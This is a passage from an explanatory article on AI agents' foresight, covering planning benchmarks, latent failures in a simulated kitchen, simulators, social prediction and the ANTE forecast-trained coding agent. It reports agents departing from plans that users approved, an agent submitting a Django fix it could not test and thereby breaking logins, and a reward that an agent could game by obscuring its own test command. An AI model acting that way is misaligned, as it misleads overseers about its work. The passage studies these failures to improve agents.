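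There is also direct evidence of prediction. GPT-6 Astra's notes described game mechanisms in shorthand and listed several moves in advance. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program for a maze with moving patrols, and the program compared its predictions with what happened. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it builds symbolic world models, though he says nobody yet knows how robust this ability is.

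Some of the other high scores depend more on software that people built around the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, gave models software that has them write a game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games by itself and 95% with this software, although the 95% includes reruns of its weakest games. The public games are also easier than the private ones used for official scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a similar approach with a smaller open model, which tested guesses in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

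These systems show how much a cycle of predicting and checking helps, but the idea of using one came from their designers. The ARC Prize Foundation excludes software written specially for the games from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the designer's.

Even the official scores come from a game in which a wrong guess usually wastes only a few moves. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing changes until the player acts. The instructions also begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model knows that there are hidden rules and that it should experiment. In real work, an agent that renames a key in a shared settings file to see what happens may learn the rule just as quickly, but only by taking down the service.

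### Agents that act without looking

In PlanBench, the solver submits a complete plan, while an agent usually decides on one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 tasks, including Blocksworld and hospital bed allocation. Ten had no solution. Agents acting step by step could ask to see the current state at any time, but an action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt.

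GPT-4o, the best of the four models, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it handed in plans but only 40% when it acted. Acting should have been at least as easy, because an agent could look up the whole task, write a complete plan and then carry it out. The researchers prove that this would score at least as well as handing in the same plan.

The instructions advised agents to check the state when unsure. They checked before only 7.3% of their actions, and never checked in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action. The lack of checking can't be the whole explanation, because a solver that submits a plan doesn't check the state either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that agents commit to one action after another before they have a complete plan. In the three-block puzzle, such an agent would put B on C before working out how to reach A.

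The models also recognised a hopeless task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They usually continued until they made an illegal move.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of which reasons at length before answering. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods being tested date from that generation. Later models may well do better. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent using o3 identified every impossible Blocksworld problem, though it solved only 60% to 80% of the possible ones. The rate of checking should worry developers more, because a model can be good at planning and still fail to check.

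### Declared plans and executed plans

Many agents write out a plan before they start, which gives users a chance to object. The plan is useful for this only if the agent follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on household tasks in a text game, two sets of web tasks, and bug fixes in real software. The model wrote a plan, and an ordinary agent loop then received it and chose actions one at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

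| Tasks | Runs that kept to the plan, by model |
|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Web (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Web (WebArena) | 42–68% |
| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |

Agents kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a plan counts only if the agent carries out every step. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 41% of four-step plans and 17% of eight-step ones.

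These percentages are approximate because the checking program agreed only weakly with two human raters. Its agreement scores were 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters agreed with each other about as weakly, at 0.35, so it is often unclear whether an agent has followed its plan.

An agent is sometimes right to leave its plan, such as when it finds that a drawer is empty and needs to look somewhere else. But the plans seem to have had little influence even where they might have helped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 44% of the household tasks without a written plan and 48% with one. On bug fixes, it completed 38% without a plan and 36% with one. Another language model rated the quality of the household plans, and its ratings had almost no relation to whether the tasks were completed.

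Success rates rose when Oota and colleagues used software that enforced the plan's structure. On the household tasks, DeepSeek's success rate was 84% with software that split the task into subgoals and assigned each one separately. It was 92% with software that tried several plans and kept the most promising result, though that method also benefits from the extra attempts. So a user who approves a plan can't count on the agent to follow it unless something enforces it.

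### What the benchmark has already noticed

If the office example were a planning benchmark, the goal would be for the key to have a clear name. The action "rename" would require that the key exists and that the agent can edit the file, and its effect would be that the key has the new name. The one-step plan "rename the key" would pass the checker.

The puzzle's writer could add a second effect, that any program still using the old name stops, and add "all programs keep running" to the goal. The one-step plan would then fail, and a good solver would update the programs first. But the solver would only have to take account of a stated consequence, while an agent at work would have to realise for itself that other programs matter.

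ARC-AGI-3 comes closer because the player has to discover the consequences of its moves. But the player is told that it is playing a game, and it learns during the game whether its moves worked. Latent failures appear later. An agent might rename a key in a file and see no error when it saves, but the change could stop a program days later. An agent that never looks for latent failures could get a perfect score on both benchmarks.

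## Simulating an outcome before acting

An agent could catch a latent failure by simulating a step before taking it, either in its own reasoning or in a copy of the situation. Two studies from 2026 tested this and got different results. In the first, a prompt to think through each step of a recipe removed up to 72% of latent failures. In the second, agents could try any move in an exact copy of their surroundings, but most did no better than agents without the copy.

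### A kitchen that keeps track of contamination

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested language models on cooking plans. They used recipes from wikiHow and Instructables to build a symbolic kitchen, a world model made of written rules. The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, which combine in about 46,800 plausible ways. Actions have preconditions and effects, as in Blocksworld. Objects have fixed properties (a knife is sharp), states that can change (raw or cooked) and a location. The language model receives these definitions and one of 100 cooking tasks, and writes a complete plan.

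A program called the executor then runs the plan in two phases. In the first, it checks the preconditions of each step and records an immediate failure if one isn't met, such as when the agent tries to chop lettuce that is still in the fridge. It also applies the step's effects, including some that produce no error message. For example, raw meat contaminates any surface it touches, and the surface contaminates the next food placed on it.

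In the second phase, after the last step, the executor looks for food that is still contaminated, uncooked or unwashed, and for appliances that are still on. These are latent failures, because they can occur even when every step was allowed. This is a shortened version of the researchers' own example:

| Step | Preconditions | Change in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slice raw chicken on the board | Met | The board becomes contaminated |
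| 2. Cook the chicken | Met | The chicken becomes safe to eat |
| 3. Slice vegetables on the same board | Met | The vegetables become contaminated |
| 4. Put the vegetables in a salad | Met | The salad contains contaminated food |
| 5. Serve the meal | Met | None |

The first phase finds nothing wrong, and the second finds the contaminated vegetables. Trying to slice the chicken without picking up the knife would have been an immediate failure at step 1. Leaving the stove on would have been a latent failure that somebody could still fix.

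Lu and colleagues call a latent failure irreversible if no later action can fix it, and they count the contaminated vegetables as an example. Whether the contamination is irreversible depends on the goal, because the executor ignores it if the food is cooked afterwards. The agent could still use the vegetables in a soup, but not in a salad.

### Six models in the kitchen

Each of six models planned all 100 meals with an ordinary prompt, then with added instructions that the researchers call counterfactual foresight simulation. Before committing to a step, the model had to work out what the agent was holding, whether the step was possible, what it would change and whether it would create a hazard. If any check failed, the model had to revise the step. Each table cell gives the result with the ordinary prompt, then with the added instructions.

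| Model | Plans without errors | Plans with a latent failure | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% / 54% | 56% / 17% | 1.11 / 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% / 52% | 29% / 20% | 1.06 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% / 24% | 32% / 24% | 0.50 / 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% / 26% | 48% / 35% | 1.66 / 1.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% / 1% | 46% / 37% | 1.73 / 1.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% / 0% | 52% / 43% | 1.09 / 0.92 |

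With the ordinary prompt, at most 17% of any model's plans were error-free. Most of the errors were immediate failures, often because the plan broke the prompt's rule that the agent can hold only one object at a time. The most common latent failure was spreading contamination. Models also left out turning off the oven once the dish was ready, and steps that recipes seldom mention, such as washing a dirty egg.

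In one plan for a bacon sandwich, GPT-5.4 put the bacon in the pan, then picked up the bread with unwashed hands and left the stove on. With the added instructions, it handled the bread and parmesan before touching the bacon, and turned off the stove before serving.

Claude's 72% reduction was in the number of latent failures per plan. The share of its plans with at least one latent failure fell much less, from 29% to 20%. A diner would probably care more about the second figure, since one contaminated ingredient is enough to make someone ill.

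### How much of the gain came from simulation

The two models that improved most could also reason more in the foresight runs. The researchers raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and turned on extended thinking for Claude. The other four models kept the same settings, and their latent failures per plan fell by only 16% to 26%. Those reductions are probably a better estimate of the prompt's own effect, although weaker models may also be worse at following the prompt.

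Lu and colleagues also tested parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking the kitchen's state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures almost unchanged, at 1.13. The hazard checks alone halved latent failures to 0.55, and the full prompt reduced them to 0.34. Tracking the kitchen's state therefore helped with latent failures only when the prompt also included the hazard checks.

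The prompt described the hazards to look for in some detail. One example was using the same cutting board for raw protein and vegetables without cleaning it, which is the fault in the salad plan. This resembles the reminders in SimpleToM, where the experimenters had already picked out the fact that mattered.

A simpler method worked about as well against latent failures. The model wrote a plan with the ordinary prompt, then reviewed it against a checklist covering food safety and appliances. This reduced latent failures to 0.40 per plan for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude. Simulating each step while planning was better at preventing immediate failures, but reviewing the finished plan seems enough to catch many latent failures.

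Feedback during execution was no substitute for either method. GPT-5.4 almost stopped making immediate failures when the executor reported the new state after each step, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.91–1.98 per plan, depending on the method. The feedback gave no warning of latent failures, and replanning added actions that could cause more of them.

### An exact copy that agents seldom used

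In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator instead of asking them to imagine the outcome of an action. They tested nine models that can interpret images on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On each turn, the agent chose an action and decided whether to carry it out or try it in the simulator. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were exact.

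The researchers compared three modes. In the hidden mode, the agent didn't know about the simulator and could only act. In the optional mode, it could use the simulator at any time. In the forced mode, the researchers instructed it to simulate each action before carrying it out. The second column below shows the share of episodes in which agents in the optional mode used the simulator at least once, and the others show how often agents completed the task.

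| Model | Used the simulator | Success, hidden | Success, optional | Success, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
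| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better with the optional simulator than without it, and their gains were small. The reported rates are consistent with 684 episodes per model, so GPT-5's gain of one percentage point is about seven episodes, which could easily be luck. With the simulator, GPT-5 crossed the frozen lake in 89% of episodes, up from 77%, but did slightly worse at finding places in the house. Maverick used the simulator in almost every episode, and its success rate fell by eight percentage points.

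I think the forced mode's results partly reflect a shortage of turns, which makes them weaker evidence against simulation than they appear. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses one of the episode's 15 turns, just as a real one does. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini did so about 12 times per episode, which left about three turns for acting, compared with the average of nine it used when the simulator was hidden. An agent that runs out of turns will fail even if it learns something from every simulation. Crossing the lake takes few moves, and GPT-5 succeeded at it more often in the forced mode (91% of episodes) than in any other.

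The researchers also tested the models on questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used the generator, and access to it made almost no difference to any model's accuracy.

### Where the agents went wrong

To find out why simulation helped or hurt, Qian and colleagues read 60 cases and listed the causes. GPT-4o then classified the rest. Its classification of the main cause matched the researchers' in 49 of the 60 cases. The researchers sorted the errors by which decision the agent got wrong. The examples in the last column apply their categories to the office.

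| Decision | Typical error | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| What to simulate | The agent simulates needlessly, or not when it matters | It tests whether the settings file will save but not whether other programs will start |
| What the result means | The agent misreads the result, or its request was too vague to produce a clear one | It takes the lack of an error message as proof that the rename is safe |
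| What to do next | The agent keeps simulating and planning without making progress | It tries one new name after another in the copy and never edits the real file |

In the tasks that required action, most problems occurred at the last decision. Agents often got stuck in loops or repeated the same plan. In the picture questions, they more often misread the result. Episodes with more simulation also tended to fail, but this doesn't show that simulating caused the failures, since a confused agent or a hard task could lead to both more simulation and failure.

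The researchers also noticed that agents often used the simulator to confirm a guess. A plausible-looking result could make an agent more confident in a wrong guess. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

### Why simulation helped in one study and not the other

The kitchen prompt told the model to simulate before every step, while agents in the optional mode had to decide when to do it. Zhang (2026) found in *Seen Is Set in Stone* that newer models also have trouble with this decision. In one of the test's stories, a dance troupe needs its dragon head on the van and has to go to the right gate. The agent can travel back in time once and load the head, but it can't change anything it has already seen in a record. It should read the parade notice, which names the gate, but avoid a photo taken after the van left, because the photo will probably show the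 head still in the hall. Looking at the photo cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Across 30 such stories, Claude Sonnet 5.5 opened the harmful record in 56% of episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%. These rates fell by a third to a half when the rules included a sentence saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible. They fell to 1%, 6% and 3% when nearly the same sentence appeared under every record. The sentence didn't say which record was harmful or why, so these models could work out the consequence themselves when reminded at the right moment. A developer could do the same for a coding agent by attaching a general reminder to every command that changes a shared file.

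The two studies also simulated different things. The kitchen prompt included questions about contamination and other conditions that matter later in the plan. The exact copy returned up to three images of what happened right after the simulated action. In Sokoban, an accurate image can show a box in a corner, but the agent still has to realise that it can never get the box out. Similarly, a spare copy of the company's software will show that the renamed key saves correctly. To find the problem, the agent has to think of running the colleague's script there as well.

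Even when a simulation contains the right information, the agent has to use it. The kitchen prompt included a definition of a problem and an instruction to revise the step if the model found one. Agents with the exact copy had to decide for themselves whether the result was good and how to respond. The kitchen study also mainly measured faults, while the other study counted completed tasks. Extra caution can reduce faults without increasing the number of tasks completed.

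### Simulating another person's response

A company can copy its software, but it can't copy a colleague. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists three distinctive features of social worlds: people can't see each other's mental states, their beliefs about a situation can change it, and shared norms partly govern what happens next. A simulation of a colleague is therefore a guess about how she might respond, and she might respond in several ways.

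*Social World Models* tests a method called Foresee and Act. An agent drafts its next message or action, and a language model predicts what will happen next, including how the other party will interpret it. The agent then revises its draft once. The researchers tried this in 100 difficult role-plays in which the agent and its partner, always GPT-4o, had private goals. An evaluator scored how well the agent achieved its goals from 0 to 10.

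Most combinations of agent and predictor did better than the agent alone, by up to 18%, but some did the same or worse. The one combination tested in both competitive and cooperative situations gained more in the competitive ones. Stronger agents weren't necessarily better predictors. GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 acting alone and Llama 4 scored 4.52, but they were about equally useful as predictors, with scores of 6.34 and 6.36.

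Foresee and Act also gives the agent a second chance to write its message, which might help even without a prediction. Another limitation is that it predicts only one response. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a seller who can ask for $90 or $80. Suppose the buyer has a 60% chance of accepting $90 and a 90% chance of accepting $80. The buyer will probably accept either price, so a seller who considers only the most likely response asks for $90. But the expected revenue is 0.6 × 90 = $54 at $90 and 0.9 × 80 = $72 at $80, so the seller should ask for $80.

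Pham and colleagues trained a small model to predict several possible responses to an action and the probability of each. To create the training data, they saved a conversation, took the same action from that point 50 times, and recorded how the other party responded and what followed. The agent proposes up to four actions, the trained model predicts the possible responses to each, and the agent then chooses an action.

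The researchers compared this with several alternatives, including an agent that chose among its own proposals without making predictions. The table shows the results for a customer negotiating a purchase, a mediator trying to bring people closer to agreement, and agents that had to share information without revealing secrets.

| Method | Customer's gain | Rise in consensus | Serious privacy violations |
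|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 180 | 0.058 | 34.9% |
| Choice among proposals, no prediction | 195 | 0.062 | 36.9% |
| Foresee and Act | 188 | 0.050 | 34.1% |
| One predicted response per proposal | 206 | 0.045 | 34.8% |
| Several responses with probabilities | 273 | 0.063 | 24.5% |

In the negotiation, Foresee and Act did slightly better than the agent alone but worse than choosing among proposals without a prediction. Some of the benefit of simulating a response may therefore come from considering more than one draft. Predicting several responses helped much more with the negotiation and with privacy, but for the mediator it raised consensus barely more than choosing without a prediction.

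In the negotiation, the less likely responses and their probabilities account for about a third of the improvement over the agent alone. When the agent used only the most likely response predicted by the same trained model, the customer's gain was still 244. Much of the rest of the improvement probably comes from training the model on the results of actual conversations, including a second stage of training that the model predicting a single response didn't get.

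An agent that wants to rename the key also needs to predict the less likely responses, because each of the ten colleagues will most likely accept the change. Such predictions help only if their probabilities are roughly right, which Pham et al. did not test.

All the partners in both studies were language models, so neither shows that simulation would improve an agent's choices when it deals with people. Some evidence suggests that simulated replies can resemble real ones. In *HumanLM* (2026), participants compared their own replies with versions simulated from a short profile of them, and 68.6% rated the system's reply as most similar or nearly identical to theirs.

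Matching a written reply is easier than matching how someone behaves over time. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with people carrying out tasks in virtual worlds. Both groups' remarks were about the same length, but the simulated users spoke roughly 40 times as often. They announced their next action in 24% of their remarks, compared with about 1% for people. The comparison includes only 154 human remarks, but the difference is very large. A simulated colleague might announce that she is about to run a script that uses the old key, giving the agent time to stop her, while the real colleague would probably run it without saying anything.

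## Coding agents that forecast what their edits will do

A coding agent can often check a prediction within seconds by running the program's tests, which makes software a good place to both train and measure foresight. In *ANTE* ("Anticipate, Then Execute"), Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write a forecast before every action and rewarded them partly for how the forecasts turned out.

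The paper's opening example is a project with 242 tests, one of which fails because of a date-parsing function. An ordinary agent changes what the function returns. The failing test now passes and the agent submits its work, but other code relied on the old output, so a test that used to pass now fails. A second agent keeps a memory of its earlier steps but makes the same mistake, because the memory covers only what has already happened. The ANTE agent notes that three other places call the function and predicts that changing its output would break them. It adds a default value instead, and all 242 tests pass.

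The example shows the behaviour the researchers wanted, but they also found the fault in real runs. In a task from Django, a web framework, an agent without forecasts fixed the reported bug but broke logins for sites with custom user accounts. It had tried to run the login tests, couldn't get them to start, and submitted its fix anyway.

### What the agent writes before it acts

Before each action, the ANTE agent writes a "belief" with three parts:

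- a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken
- a forecast of whether the test it is about to run will pass, fail or give no clear verdict, and whether the command will finish without an error
- a decision to trust the forecast or abstain, which means waiting for the real result before relying on it.

The agent then acts, and a simple program reads the actual result from the output. An agent can be confident that an action will fail, and it should be when it runs a script to reproduce a bug it hasn't fixed yet.

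These forecasts are narrower than the date example suggests. The agent forecasts pass or fail only for actions that run a test. When it edits a file, the test field is always "no verdict", and the agent predicts only whether the editing command will work. It could warn that three callers will break only in its free-form reasoning, which the program doesn't check, or in its forecast for the next test run. Training could still improve the edits indirectly, since the same network produces the reasoning, the forecasts and the actions.

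### Rewarding a forecast

The model first learned the format from 12,500 successful attempts by stronger models at 6,729 tasks. Ge and colleagues filled in the forecasts afterwards from the recorded results and marked every test run "abstain". In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each task, and training strengthened whatever earned more reward.

One part of this training, the prediction loss, penalises the model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. For a single forecast it is:

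$$L=-\ln p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the model gave to the actual result $y$. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8 and 1.61 if it was 0.2.

A separate reward concerns the decision to trust. The agent gains $\alpha$ for trusting a correct forecast and loses $\gamma$ for trusting a wrong one. If a forecast has a probability $p$ of being correct, trusting it earns on average:

$$p\,\alpha-(1-p)\,\gamma$$

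The designer chooses a target accuracy $q$ and wants trusting to pay only above it. The average must therefore be zero when $p=q$, which gives $q\alpha=(1-q)\gamma$, or:

$$\gamma=\alpha\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For a target of 0.8, the fraction is 0.8/0.2, so the penalty for trusting a wrong forecast must be four times the reward for trusting a correct one. If the reward is 0.05, the penalty is 0.20. Trusting a forecast then yields an average of 0.025 if it is 90% likely to be correct, and -0.025 if it is 70% likely.

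Abstaining also carries a small penalty, 0.02 in ANTE, so that the agent can't avoid all risk without losing some reward. This penalty lowers the accuracy above which trusting is the better choice to $(\gamma-0.02)/(\alpha+\gamma)$. The table compares the worked example with the values Ge and colleagues used.

| | Target of 0.8 | ANTE's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct trusted forecast | 0.05 | 0.05 |
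| Penalty for a wrong trusted forecast | 0.20 | 0.0625 |
| Trusting earns a positive reward above | 80% | 56% |
| Trusting beats abstaining above | 72% | 38% |

"Trust" is a weak endorsement in ANTE, because an agent that maximises this reward should trust a forecast with a 40% chance of being right. A developer who wanted "trust" to mean that nobody needs to check the result would have to set a much larger penalty.

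The agent gets no trust reward for correctly predicting that a test will give no verdict, because it could force that result by obscuring its own test command.

### Credit for individual steps

Reinforcement learning usually gives every step of an attempt the same credit. In one successful attempt, the agent made an edit at step 30 that broke two tests and removed that edit at step 41, and both steps got equal credit.

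ANTE compares test runs across the attempts at a task. For each one, it adds up the trust rewards from that step to the end of the attempt, and calls the total $W$. It then computes:

$$S=W-\tfrac{1}{2}(V+Q)$$

Here $V$ is the average total for test runs with the same forecast, and $Q$ is the average for those that also have the same decision. In the worked example, the agent correctly trusts a forecast of failure, with $W=0.03$, $V=-0.019$ and $Q=0.009$. The step gets an adjustment of +0.035, which ANTE rescales and adds to the credit for the whole attempt.

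The adjustment gives more precise credit for testing and forecasting than for editing, because it applies only to steps that ran a test with a clear result. An edit still gets the same credit as the rest of the attempt, so this method would credit the harmful edit at step 30 and its removal at step 41 equally.

### How much of the gain comes from forecasting

Ge and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. To solve one, an agent must make the relevant failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. The open model Qwen3-32B solved 25.0% of the issues before the extra training and 57.2% after ANTE.

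Most of that gain came from ordinary training. The researchers trained comparison agents on the same tasks, starting from the same recorded attempts, with parts of the belief removed. The columns show model size in billions of parameters.

| Agent after reinforcement learning | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| Summary only | 25.2% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| Full belief and prediction loss | 25.4% | 43.6% | 54.2% |
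| Full ANTE | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% |

At 32B, training without any belief accounts for 26.0 of the 32.2 points gained, and ANTE adds the other 6.2. Of those 6.2 points, the summary alone contributed 1.4, and forecasting and its rewards contributed about 4.8. Before reinforcement learning, the agent that wrote forecasts solved 46.4% and the one without a belief solved 45.8%, so writing forecasts made almost no difference on its own.

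The last row of the table adds the trust reward and the step credit at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. At 7B, ANTE's two-point lead over the summary-only agent is close to its standard error of 1.7 points. The 32B result is much clearer, but the repeated evaluations used only one trained model per method, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

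During training, the 32B agent's forecasts of test results improved from 44% correct to 69%. Part of this improvement may come from the agent choosing to run tests whose results are easier to predict.

A better test is whether the agent correctly predicts if its whole attempt has succeeded. Its forecasts were right for 73.2% of attempts, while always predicting success would have been right for about 57%. Their Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.48, compared with 0.36 for a 32B model that other researchers had trained specifically to judge such attempts, or 0.45 when that model could see the correct fix.

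In another test, the agent used its forecasts to choose actions. When it abstained or predicted failure, it proposed three alternatives and carried out the action with the most favourable forecast. This raised the score by 1.4 points at 7B, 2.4 at 14B and 0.6 (three issues) at 32B. At 7B, it used about 31% more tokens than a single ordinary attempt.

Choosing the most favourable forecast can also reward unfounded optimism. In one Django task, the agent was about to run a script to reproduce a bug it hadn't fixed. The winning alternative came with a forecast that the script would pass, but the script failed. The failure was still useful because it confirmed the bug.

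ANTE-32B scored higher than the other open models it was compared with, including some with 72 billion parameters, but it is well behind the best models of late 2026. Stronger models may already have much of the skill this training teaches, and so may gain less from it. But ANTE's lead over training without a belief grew from 2.8 points at 7B to 6.2 at 32B. The 32B model also belongs to a newer family than the two smaller ones, so size may not be the only reason the lead grew.

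### Does the foresight transfer?

Ge and colleagues repeated the training with a 9B model that works through a command line. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the agent without a belief solved 18.0%, the summary-only agent 20.2% and ANTE 24.7%. The method therefore worked in a second setting, but the model was trained for that setting too.

In a stricter test, the 32B models answered eleven sets of questions on code, logic, mathematics and science without acting as agents. ANTE scored higher than the model without a belief on all eleven sets, averaging 83.3% against 77.1%. The researchers interpret this as foresight carrying over to other fields.

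The pattern of gains makes that explanation doubtful. Predicting a program's output is the task most like forecasting a test result, and ANTE gained only 1.8 points on one set of such questions. It gained 16.7 points on a mathematics competition, but that is only five more correct answers out of 30.

Some of the gap may also exist because ordinary training made the comparison model worse. A separate evaluation by Meta lists the original Qwen3-32B at 97.2% on MATH500, another set of mathematics problems. ANTE also scored 97.2%, while the comparison model scored 94.8%. The test conditions may have differed, but ANTE seems to have preserved the original model's ability on these problems rather than improved it.

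### Learning to predict without a reward for forecasts

That evaluation comes from *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), which introduced the Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The team believed a model should learn what code does when it runs as well as what it looks like, so they recorded the values of a program's variables after each line ran and trained the model to predict them.

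One of their examples starts with $y=1$ and runs the instruction "add $y\times i$ to $y$" for $i=0$, 1 and 2. The model has to predict that $y$ becomes 1, 2, then 6. The team collected records like this for more than 120 million functions. They added 3 million records of agents fixing bugs and trained the model to predict the agents' actions and the computer's responses.

The model learned to do this well, predicting about 97% of the intermediate states exactly on one set of short programs. But the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only final outcomes, such as whether a bug fix passed the tests. ANTE instead checks the agent's forecasts while the agent works and trains it on the results.

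An experiment with smaller, 8B models shows why the difference might matter. The team trained them on different data mixtures, then measured how well they predicted programs' output and how many SWE-bench Verified issues they solved.

| Training data | Output predicted correctly | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus line-by-line records | 73.9% | 18.4% |
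| The same, plus records of agents | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The line-by-line records greatly improved prediction but did not improve bug fixing. The records of agents did improve bug fixing, though they contain examples of bug fixes, so the gain may have come from imitation. Predicting what a finished program will do is apparently a different skill from choosing a good change to it.

The full Code World Model solved 53.9% of the issues in a single attempt, 3.3 points below ANTE. This gap is weak evidence about the two training methods, because the models started from different points and used different software to carry out their actions. With other agent software, the Code World Model's score fell to between 36.0% and 42.6%.

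### Failures outside the tests

In the date example, the damage showed up in the project's own tests. But renaming the key in the office's settings file might stop a program elsewhere even if every test in the agent's project passes. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model to predict this kind of failure. They put a software system into a known state, tried several changes from that same state and recorded which other components broke.

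The standard alternative is to trace recorded dependencies, which shows what a change could affect but not what it will break. On artificial systems it hadn't seen, the model had an F1 score of 0.571, compared with 0.431 for tracing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method finds most of the real failures and raises few false alarms.

Tracing was still better for recorded connections. The trained model was better at finding failures through unrecorded connections, though it scored only about 0.20 on these in real software libraries. The agent in the office would probably need both methods, and it could still miss the colleague's script.

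The model's forecasts are probabilities, so an agent can use them to decide whether to update another component in advance. Su and colleagues' rule is to do so if the component's chance of breaking exceeds the cost of the update divided by the cost of the failure. The same comparison gave the 4% threshold for asking the colleague. Tracing can't be used with this rule because it marks a program only as affected or unaffected, without a probability. The rule doesn't account for whether the colleague will object to the change.

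### Predicting an experiment before running it

Tests often finish in seconds, but training a machine-learning model can take days, so a correct forecast of the result saves much more time. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) measured how well frontier models make such forecasts. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the program's score and for the other half to seem plausible but worsen it.

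The models implemented their ideas, and the researchers ran the programs. Five models then predicted each new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change. The table shows how often they correctly predicted the direction of the change in score, along with $R^2$, the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes.

| Model | Correct direction | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
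| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 |

Always predicting a worse score would have been right roughly 57% of the time, and all five models beat that. In one competition, programs had to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Fable proposed telling the program whether the giver's name was known, since a known name strongly suggests that somebody gave a pizza. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus had predicted a rise of 2.96, while Kimi had predicted a fall.

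Even Opus made large mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change meant to worsen a program that identifies dog breeds. Opus predicted that the program's score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When the actual change was 2 standard deviations, Opus predicted about 1.2 on average. But the largest actual changes include some that no forecaster could have expected, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would seem too cautious about them.

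Someone deciding whether to run an experiment would find it more useful to know how large the actual change tends to be for a given prediction. This is $R^2$ divided by the slope of the researchers' fitted line. For Opus it is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so when Opus predicts a gain of 1 standard deviation, the actual gain tends to be about 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure, all five models overestimated the size of changes, but by less than GPT-4 did for survey experiments.

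The forecasts are good enough to help decide which experiments to run first. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea Opus ranks highest would improve on an average idea by about 70% as much as choosing the best idea would. The experiments were small, limited to 15 minutes, and run only once each, so some of the apparent forecasting errors may come from random variation in the results.

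Models also need foresight to propose changes that will improve a score. Fable's attempts at improvement succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi's 52%. When asked for forecasts, GPT-6 Astra correctly predicted the direction of 76% of all the changes, so it might have discarded some of its bad ideas if it had forecast the effect of each one first.

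## Coding agents that model the user

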